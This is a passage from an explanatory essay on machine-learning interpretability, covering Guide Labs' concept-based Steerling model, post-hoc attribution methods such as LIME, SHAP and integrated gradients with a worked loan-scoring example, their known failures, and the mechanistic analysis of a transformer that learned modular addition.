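For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 71%. Training compares P with the label, so one strongly active token is enough to make P high, and the model has to learn which token that should be.

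Madsen and colleagues stress that the split of each logit is exact. This is true but guarantees little, because ε is defined as whatever k and u leave over. The three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were meaningless and ε carried all the information. Unlike the bottlenecks for images, this one doesn't block any information by its structure, so only training encourages the model to use the concepts. Guide Labs randomly removes some of ε during training, penalises the model when the unknown concepts fail to account for what the named ones leave over, and penalises overlap between the two groups. Early in training, it also often replaces the predicted activations with the true labels to reduce concept leakage.

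### What Steerling gives up

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with open models of similar size, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The last column is for versions trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | MMLU | Average of 7 tests | Average of 6 tests, after instruction training |
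|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, the six other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% behind, close to the roughly 10% that Madsen and colleagues report. After instruction training, the gap is much wider, with Steerling scoring 33.6 and the other models averaging 45.4. Madsen and colleagues argue that Steerling is still competitive because they estimate that the other models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

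This comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because the models also differ in their training data and most of them are not diffusion models. LLaDA, which is one, scores 10 points higher than Steerling on the first average, but it had more compute. Some of Steerling's deficit comes from mistakes that had little to do with interpretability. Guide Labs masked too many tokens late in training, which lowered the model's MMLU score by about a quarter from its best, and included too little mathematics and code. The second stage of training repaired much of this damage.

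Guide Labs ran a fairer test on smaller models. It trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models on the same text, with and without the concept module. The loss fell steadily with more compute in every case, and slightly faster in the models with the module. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models scale.

That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the faster improvement is partly an artefact. The concept list is equally long in every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling, which puts the smallest models at a disadvantage. The largest runs without concepts also used only about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 760 times as many. When Madsen and colleagues extrapolated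 from the small models with concepts, their better method predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, but it can't show what loss the same model would have reached without the module.

### How much goes through the named concepts?

For each prediction, Madsen and colleagues calculate a "concept contribution", using the sizes of the three parts of the logit regardless of their signs:

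(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

On average, 87.6% of each prediction passes through concepts after the second stage of training, and 89.3% after instruction training. These figures combine named and unknown concepts, and three quarters of the concepts are unknown. The share that passes through named concepts could therefore be large or quite small.

The measure can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 4.5 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is 9.5/10.5, or about 90%, even though the concepts mostly cancel out and the residual supplies 1 of the final 1.5. Guide Labs tried removing the residual, which raises the concept contribution to 100% by definition. This hurt the model's abilities enough that the company kept the residual, so the concepts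 evidently don't capture everything the model needs.

Changing a concept and seeing how the text changes is a more direct test of whether the concept's name fits. Guide Labs does this by steering, which means adding the concept's vector to the hidden state inside the transformer. It tried 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model score each text from 0 to 2, once for how strongly the concept was present and once for quality. After the first stage of training, steering had a combined score of 1.02, compared with 1.16 for describing the concept in the prompt. Steering worked poorly for less common concepts, about a third of which never became active however strongly Guide Labs steered toward them.

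Guide Labs traced this failure to Steerling never having encountered such a push in training. It then trained the model to respond to an added concept vector, which raised the steering score to 1.15, about level with the earlier result for prompting. The named concepts therefore influence what Steerling writes, but building them into the computation was not enough to make them reliable controls, which required separate training.

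### Does superposition sneak through?

Sharkey and colleagues make the more general objection that superposition can "sneak through" the constraints of interpretability by design. If a network predicts better by packing extra features into overlapping directions, training will tend to produce this overlap wherever the design allows it.

Madsen and colleagues reply that Steerling's concept module "sidesteps superposition by construction", because each concept has its own learned vector. Researchers studying ordinary models have to search for directions that may or may not behave like concepts, whereas in Steerling they already know where each concept is.

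This is a real advantage because it solves the problem of finding the directions, but they still overlap. Steerling has 134,928 concept vectors, and the hidden state of a model this size has only a few thousand dimensions, so most of the vectors can't be perpendicular to one another. The unknown concepts are packed even more tightly because, to save memory, Guide Labs builds all 101,196 of their vectors from combinations of the same 256, which confines them to a space of at most 256 dimensions. This is superposition in the sense that the model stores more features than there are dimensions. It probably does less harm because at most 160 concepts are active for any token.

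Interference between directions also affects attempts to suppress a concept. When Guide Labs subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, words about publishing became less likely, as intended, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company now adjusts the likelihood of only the words that the concept makes more likely, which prevents this side effect but leaves the vectors unchanged.

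Concept leakage is also possible. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that contains hidden information about gender, and none of their four measures of interpretability tests for this directly. One measures only linear overlap between the named and unknown parts. It rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, so the two parts became harder to tell apart.

Even a perfect concept module would explain only the end of the computation. The transformer layers that produce the hidden state contain most of Steerling's parameters, and the design doesn't stop them from using superposition. Madsen and colleagues promise correct answers to particular questions, such as how much a concept adds to a logit, not a model that people can understand throughout. A reader can find out that the concept "mortgage lending" raised the score of "loan", but needs other methods to learn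 how the model detected that concept in the text.

Weight sparsity is a better response to Sharkey and colleagues because it applies inside the layers, where superposition would otherwise occur. It still doesn't guarantee interpretability. Gao and colleagues warn that sparse features may keep several meanings or lack a stable one, so after training someone has to check what each feature does. Weight-sparse models therefore aid mechanistic analysis more than they replace it.

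### Converting an existing model

Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch. Madsen and colleagues argue that doing so is worthwhile because pretraining shapes a model's representations from the start, while later training has to rearrange what is already there. They expect their approach to work on existing models too, but with weaker guarantees.

One way to convert an existing model is to add a bottleneck to its layers and then continue training, as Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2024) do in *Codebook Features*. The bottleneck replaces each activation vector with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, the codebook, so a researcher can record which entries the model used instead of reading thousands of numbers. The training objective rewards both good predictions and a close match to the original activations. Training needs no concept labels, and many entries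 have recognisable meanings. Tamkin and colleagues report only a modest loss of performance, but Gao and colleagues note that the experiments used relatively small models and few tasks.

B-cos language models change the arithmetic instead. An ordinary neuron multiplies its input vector x by a weight vector w. As Gao and colleagues explain, a B-cos neuron scales w to length 1, giving ŵ, and computes:

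‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B × the sign of cos(x, ŵ)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and the cosine measures how closely x and ŵ point in the same direction. If B is 1, this is an ordinary dot product. If B is 2, an input with a cosine of 0.9 produces 0.81 per unit of length, and an input with a cosine of 0.3 produces only 0.09. The ratio between the two outputs is 9, up from 3 when B is 1, so training strongly pushes the weights to line up with the evidence that matters for the task.

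The output also equals ŵ·x multiplied by |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1). For any one input this factor is a number, so a researcher can treat each layer as linear and combine all the layers into a single linear calculation that shows how much each word of the input contributed. *B-cos LM* (Wang et al., 2025) converts pretrained language models in this way while training them for specific tasks, and reports performance similar to ordinary task training. But the factors change with every input, so each explanation applies to only one text. A B-cos model therefore gives the same kind of information as post-hoc explanation, with the advantage that the explanation comes from the model's own arithmetic.

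These conversions suit different needs. A bank that already has a text classifier for customer complaints could convert it to a B-cos model and see which words led to each decision. But the bank could not use the result to check whether the classifier relies on a concept such as "financial hardship", because the method attributes decisions to words, not concepts.

If the bank used Steerling and needed a concept that wasn't on the list, such as seasonal work, the model could still write about it. The information would pass through related named concepts, unknown concepts or the residual. A strict bottleneck would lose it. But the bank would have no "seasonal work" activation to read or adjust unless it labelled text and trained the model further, as with other concept bottlenecks. It could instead find an unknown concept that seems to represent seasonal work and name it, but it would have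 to test whether the name was right, just as it would for a feature in an ordinary model.

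## How do post-hoc methods explain a single decision, and can they be trusted?

Making a model readable by design requires training it, or at least retraining it, but a bank that already has a working network usually wants an explanation of that network as it stands. Most post-hoc methods provide an attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. For a flagged loan applicant, the numbers might be 0.9 for missed payments, 0.4 for debts and −0.2 for income.

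The difficulty is that "contributed" can mean several things. A tiny model is enough to show this:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

Suppose x₁ is 1 if an applicant has missed payments and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if the applicant has heavy debts and 0 if not. The model outputs 1, which flags the applicant, only if both x₁ and x₂ are 1. We want to explain the flag for an applicant at (1, 1) by comparing them with a baseline applicant at (0, 0), who has neither problem.

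The simplest method is to remove one input at a time. Without the missed payments, the output falls from 1 to 0, so missed payments get an attribution of 1. Debts get 1 for the same reason. Both numbers correctly show that removing either problem alone would remove the flag. But they add up to 2, while the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline, so the bank can't treat them as shares of the output.

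### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They start from the idea that a complicated model may behave almost linearly close to one particular input. LIME finds a linear model for that neighbourhood in four steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of readable parts that are either on or off. For a text these are its words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels.
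2. Switch off random selections of parts, thousands of times, and run the original model on each altered input. In an image, LIME switches a patch off by turning it grey.
3. Give each altered input a weight, which is smaller the less it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, with only a few non-zero slopes so that a person can read it. The slopes are the explanation.

The fit minimises the sum, over all altered inputs z, of:

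π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the pattern of on and off parts that produced z, f is the original model and g is the linear one. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original input, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

The loan example has only four patterns, so LIME could try them all. The model outputs 1 for the pattern with both problems and 0 for the other three. If all four patterns have equal weight, the best linear fit is g = −1/4 + ½x₁ + ½x₂. It predicts 3/4 instead of 1 for the flagged applicant and is off by 1/4 on each of the other patterns. No linear model can fit all four exactly, because missed payments change the output only when the applicant also has heavy debts.

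However, LIME gives more weight to patterns near the original. Suppose the patterns with one part off count half as much as the original, and the pattern with both parts off counts a quarter as much. The slopes then rise from 1/2 to 2/3. As the neighbourhood narrows, they approach 1, which is the result of removing one input at a time. So even for the same decision by the same model, the explanation depends on the neighbourhood width σ, which the user has to choose.

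Real inputs have too many patterns to try them all, so LIME samples them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as fairly robust to the resulting noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The choice of readable parts also limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no list of patches can explain because the colour is in all of them.

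### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. If the applicant's inputs are revealed to the model one by one, each input can be credited with the change it causes in the output. In the loan example, if missed payments come first, the output stays at 0, and debts then get the full credit of 1. In the opposite order, missed payments get the full credit. The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all possible orders, which here is 1/2 for each.

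For n inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i. The term v(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is ½, so the value for missed payments is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

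Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. First, the attributions and the baseline output must add up to the model's output. Second, an absent input must get an attribution of zero. Third, if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's attribution must not fall.

They also show that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. These weights are infinite for the patterns with every input on or every input off, which forces the linear model to match the original model exactly on those two patterns. LIME's usual weights don't have this effect. The equal-weight fit above gives the same slopes as the Shapley values only because the example is so small. For a product of three inputs, each Shapley value is 1/3, but the equal-weight slopes are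 1/4.

The weak point of SHAP is v(S), because a network that takes income as an input can't run without a value for it. SHAP therefore averages the output over possible values of the unknown inputs. The usual shortcut is to take these values from other applicants, ignoring the known inputs. This can create an applicant with a very low income and an enormous mortgage, and nobody knows whether the network's output for such an applicant is meaningful.

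But when the average is restricted to realistic combinations, SHAP can give a large attribution to an irrelevant input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies that show this. Suppose the bank's network uses income but ignores postcodes. Knowing that the applicant lives in a poor area changes her expected income and therefore her expected score, so SHAP attributes part of her score to her postcode.

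### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a network's output is its slope with respect to each input. It is easy to compute, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that it fails to measure an input's contribution where the output has levelled off. Suppose the risk score rises with each of the first three missed payments and then stays flat. An applicant with six missed payments has a high score because of them, but the gradient for that input is zero.

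Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the loan example, both inputs equal α at a fraction α of the way along the line. The gradient of x₁ × x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is also α. The average of α between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so missed payments and debts each get 1/2.

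In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness. If they don't, the sum needs more points.

The baseline is supposed to represent the absence of information, and for images it is usually a black picture. Because the formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph always gets zero, even if the network relies on it. The choice of baseline also matters in the loan example. If the baseline is an applicant at (1, 0), who also has missed payments but no heavy debts, the flagged applicant's missed payments get 0 and her debts get 1. This is a sensible explanation of why the bank flagged her and not him, but it would mislead her if she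 took it to mean that her missed payments didn't matter.

### What the differences mean

The table shows the results for the flagged applicant. The last column is the baseline output, or the intercept for the linear fits, plus the attributions. The true output is 1.

| Method | Missed payments | Heavy debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
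| Linear fit, more weight nearby | 2/3 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

These calculations are all correct. Removing one input measures what the output would be without it, while Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the output among the inputs.

Even integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values assign 1/2 to each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

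A list with one number per input also can't show that two inputs interact. For the flagged applicant, the model (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the same output, Shapley values and integrated gradients as x₁ × x₂. But if she pays off her debts, the product falls to 0 and the average only to 1/2, so the attributions don't tell her how much paying them off would help. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that integrated gradients don't address interactions between inputs. Some methods for embedding models attribute a similarity score to pairs of tokens because of such interactions.

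### The case for explaining a finished model

The main advantage of these methods is that the bank can keep its network without retraining it or losing accuracy. LIME and the general version of SHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work on boosted trees, neural networks and any model that later replaces them. Integrated gradients need the network's gradients but don't require changing the network.

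Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, report that companies mainly use post-hoc explanations, even when assessing loans and insurance risks. (This is a different Madsen from the one who worked on Steerling.) They usually lack the expertise to build their own interpretable models, and the simple, readily available ones, such as decision trees, often can't compete with a pretrained network. Many companies therefore find it impractical to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, as Rudin recommends.

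There is also evidence that explanations can help people choose between models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94% right on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them from the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, it got only 57% right. A second classifier, trained on cleaned data, got 69% right on the web pages but only 89% on the original held-out posts. Anyone comparing scores on the held-out posts would therefore have chosen the first classifier. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at choosing the second after reading the explanations.

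In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

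These experiments show that an attribution can reveal a flaw that people recognise once it is pointed out, but not that an attribution is correct when it highlights something sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues tested correctness separately, using product-review classifiers simple enough that they knew which words the classifiers relied on. LIME found over 90% of those words. But the classifiers were sparse linear models and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, and these are much easier to approximate with a sparse linear fit than a large network is.

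### Sanity checks

For an image, an attribution is usually a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly mattered. If a map for a photograph of a bird highlights the bird, most people will find it convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether such maps depend on the network at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps for a trained network with maps for the same network after its weights are replaced with random numbers. The replacement starts at the last layer and continues back to the first, so each step destroys more of what the network had learned. In a second test, a new network is trained on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so an explanation of its decisions should differ from an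 explanation for one trained with correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. A developer who used guided backpropagation to look for errors in a network would mostly see the outlines in the photograph.

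With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions, which distinguish evidence for the label from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method in effect multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. The attributions do depend on the network, but someone who only glances at the heatmap could easily miss the change.

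A later repetition of the tests, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. The failure therefore seems to be specific to methods like guided backpropagation rather than a general fault of attribution. However, a program that turned the network's weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because it would produce a completely different map for every set of weights. Adebayo and colleagues offer their tests only as a way to rule methods out. They also cite attacks showing that people can deliberately manipulate some explanations.

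### When methods disagree

If several methods pass such tests but give different explanations, the user has to choose among them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such disagreement in their daily work. This is evidence that practitioners notice disagreement, but it doesn't measure how large or harmful the disagreement usually is.

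More computation would remove the disagreement caused by LIME's sampling, but not the rest, since the methods disagree about x₁ × x₂ even though every calculation there is exact. A bank that gets different answers from LIME and SHAP may have asked two different questions. It should decide which question it wants answered before it runs either method, because otherwise it can pick the explanation it likes best.

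*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests including agreement between explanation methods in the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This would spare users some confusion, but it requires training the model with explanations in mind, which loses the main advantage of post-hoc methods. Agreement also doesn't prove that an explanation is right. For example, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly about both x₁ × x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, but neither method distinguishes the two functions.

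### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general theorem about this kind of ambiguity. They study how the output changes when an input changes slightly. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would reduce her risk score. Many people would look at the sign of the attribution for income, or assume that income makes no difference if the attribution is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second assumption in a study of cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result.

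The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, while LIME is not complete.

The proof is easiest to see with one input. Suppose two networks predict risk from income alone, the applicant earns 40,000 and the baseline is an income of 20,000. Both networks give a score of 0.3 at both incomes. Completeness then forces the attribution to be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for both. But the score could be falling as income passes 40,000 in one network and rising in the other. If both networks instead gave a score of 0.1 at 20,000, both attributions would become 0.2, even though the networks would behave the same as before near the applicant's income. Bilodeau and colleagues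 can therefore produce any attribution for any behaviour close to the applicant by adjusting the model far from her. Linearity lets them extend the argument to models with many inputs.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- **The inputs:** The input in question can vary over some interval around its current value, and the baseline includes at least some cases outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
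- **The models:** The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't.

Now suppose the bank has some rule for deciding from the attribution whether more income would raise or lower the score. Let the rule's specificity be its lowest success rate on any model where the score falls, and its sensitivity its lowest success rate on any model where the score rises. The theorem states that:

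specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

This worst-case result shows that infinitely many misleading pairs of models exist, but not that training often produces them. A rule could work well on most of the networks that banks use and still fail the theorem's standard. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation by calculating that, in a family of very simple curves, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also ran experiments.

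They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per network. To measure how each network actually behaved, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then used the attributions to predict whether increasing the input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost every dataset. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

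The tabular results are a serious problem for anyone who uses SHAP to advise applicants on what to change. The image results are less worrying, because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate input. People normally use a saliency map to find the region that mattered, not to predict the effect of slightly brightening one pixel.

Several approaches still work despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. For small enough changes, the gradient gives the right answer because it measures the local slope and doesn't use a baseline. For larger changes, the bank can rerun the application with a higher income and read the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough repeated runs always work, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, without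 false alarms, over 90% of cases where a joint change of 5% in ten inputs shifts the output by more than 1%. This estimate assumes that the output can't change faster than the inputs.

The information that SHAP loses is easy to see in the additive models that a bank can build from scratch. For such a model, the SHAP attribution of missed payments is the height of the missed-payments curve for this applicant minus the curve's average height over other applicants. A loan officer with the whole curve can also see whether it rises or falls from the applicant's position, which is part of the information lost when SHAP reduces the curve to one number.

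### Attribution for language models

A language model makes a separate decision for every token it writes, so one attribution explains only one token of the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a translation network one output token at a time. When the network translated "good morning" into German, most of the attribution for "Morgen" went to "morning". Anyone who knows both languages would expect this, so it is weak evidence that the method describes the network correctly.

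A better test is to delete the words with the highest attributions and see whether the output changes. But a text with missing words is unlike the text the model was trained on, and the output may change for that reason alone. Madsen and colleagues describe how researchers have dealt with this by training language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 on incomplete texts, so that inputs with missing words resemble the training data. Both models are small by current standards, and this solution again requires extra training.

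Madsen and colleagues conclude from the published tests that the faithfulness of an attribution method depends on both the task and the model. If so, a bank that has checked a method on its complaints classifier should check it again before using it on a chatbot. Gao and colleagues object that post-hoc methods only approximate a language model, but this is a general judgement rather than a measurement. Adebayo's and Bilodeau's teams ran their experiments on much smaller networks, so their results can't show how often attributions mislead people in larger models, although the problem of choosing a baseline remains there.

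Users can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. Madsen and colleagues warn that people train models to write explanations that sound right to humans, who don't know how the models work. In 2024 they saw little evidence that such explanations were faithful, and considered them potentially dangerous because they were so convincing.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Some defenders of post-hoc methods accept much of this criticism but reply that an explanation doesn't have to be conclusive. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. Madsen and colleagues, who are critical of both post-hoc and interpretable-by-design approaches, give drug discovery as a suitable use. An attribution may suggest which part of a genetic sequence is responsible for producing a protein, and scientists can then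 test this in the laboratory. If the suggestion is wrong, they lose some time, but nobody acts on a false explanation.

Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar experience with a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a certain target. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions to several atoms in the same molecule, even though they were bonded to different atoms. This was suspicious because an atom's neighbours should matter. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about bonds, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds always contributed equally. The attributions had shown them where to look for a design fault, but hadn't proved that there was one.

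This is a good defence if someone runs the test and the attribution is better than chance at suggesting what to test. Bilodeau and colleagues' results suggest that SHAP may not meet the second condition when the question is how an applicant can improve her score. SHAP is more useful for questions like whether the bank's network relies on postcodes. If postcodes rank near the top for many applicants, an analyst can change only the postcode in a few thousand applications and see how much the scores move.

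The defence doesn't help an applicant who receives the attribution in a letter, because she can't run the network. Instead of telling her that missed payments contributed 0.9 to her score, the bank could recalculate the score with one missed payment rather than three and tell her the result. She would then know how the network responds to that change in her own application, but not how it arrives at its scores or whether it would respond the same way for anyone else.

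## How does mechanistic analysis explain why a network generalises?

A recalculated score covers only one applicant. To know how its network will treat new applicants, the bank has to rely on the hypothesis that generalisation arises from shared computation and find the steps the network applies to many applications.

A network that generalises almost certainly uses some of the same steps on different inputs, because a network that merely stored an answer for each training example would have no answer for a new one. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to cover a whole class of inputs, and researchers should test it on inputs that the network never trained on. The shared steps may still be numerous or complicated, and some inputs may be handled by different steps.

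### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps:

1. **Decomposition:** The researcher splits the network into parts. Neurons are the obvious choice, but because many are polysemantic, researchers often use directions in the space of activations instead, which they may find with a sparse autoencoder.
2. **Description:** The researcher proposes what each part does, including which inputs activate it and how it affects later parts.
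3. **Validation:** The researcher tests the descriptions. If they fail, she has to change them or split the network differently.

Researchers usually validate an explanation by intervening in the network's computation. In ablation, they remove a part's contribution and measure how much worse the output gets. They either set the part's activation to zero (zero ablation) or replace it with its average over many inputs (mean ablation). They can also remove everything except the parts in the explanation. If the network still works, those parts are sufficient for the task.

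Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it has on a different input. This is a more specific test because the description has to predict the new output, not just that the output will get worse. For example, the test for misrepresentation copies a heavily indebted applicant's pattern into the computation for a debt-free applicant.

The result of an ablation can depend on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling, which uses values from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. One possible reason is that an activation of exactly zero may never occur in normal use, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of its usual behaviour.

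### A network that learned to add

The most thoroughly studied example is modular addition, which works like a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo p, with p = 113.

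The network has four attention heads followed by a layer of 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign, and it scores all 113 possible answers. Each number is an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 7 comes after 6.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

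In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and then, after a delay, abruptly begins to generalise. This is useful for studying generalisation because the network's data and architecture stay the same throughout.

### The circuit

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for a + b. Since a full turn leads back to the same point, sums of p or more wrap round automatically.

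The network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), rather than as an angle. These are called Fourier features, after the technique of describing a pattern as a sum of waves. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
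   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every candidate answer c, and use them to calculate its score:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. The network does the same for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For example, take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4. The sum is 7, so the right answer is 2. If k = 1, each number is 72° further round the circle than the one before, which puts 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. Together they make 504°, or 144° after removing a full turn, and 144° is the position of 2. In coordinates, step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809 and a sine of 0.588, which are the coordinates of 144°. The candidates then score as follows:

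| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.309. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and every wrong answer −0.5, because the waves agree only at the right answer. (Frequencies 3 and 4 would give the same scores as 2 and 1.)

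Using several frequencies matters even more when p is 113. With only one, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### Testing the circuit

Nanda and colleagues first looked for these waves in the trained weights. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the embedding, and later parts of the network mainly used 5 of them. The researchers then approximated the network's scores as a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over those five frequencies, fitting one weight for each. With only these five fitted weights, the formula explained 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million scores.

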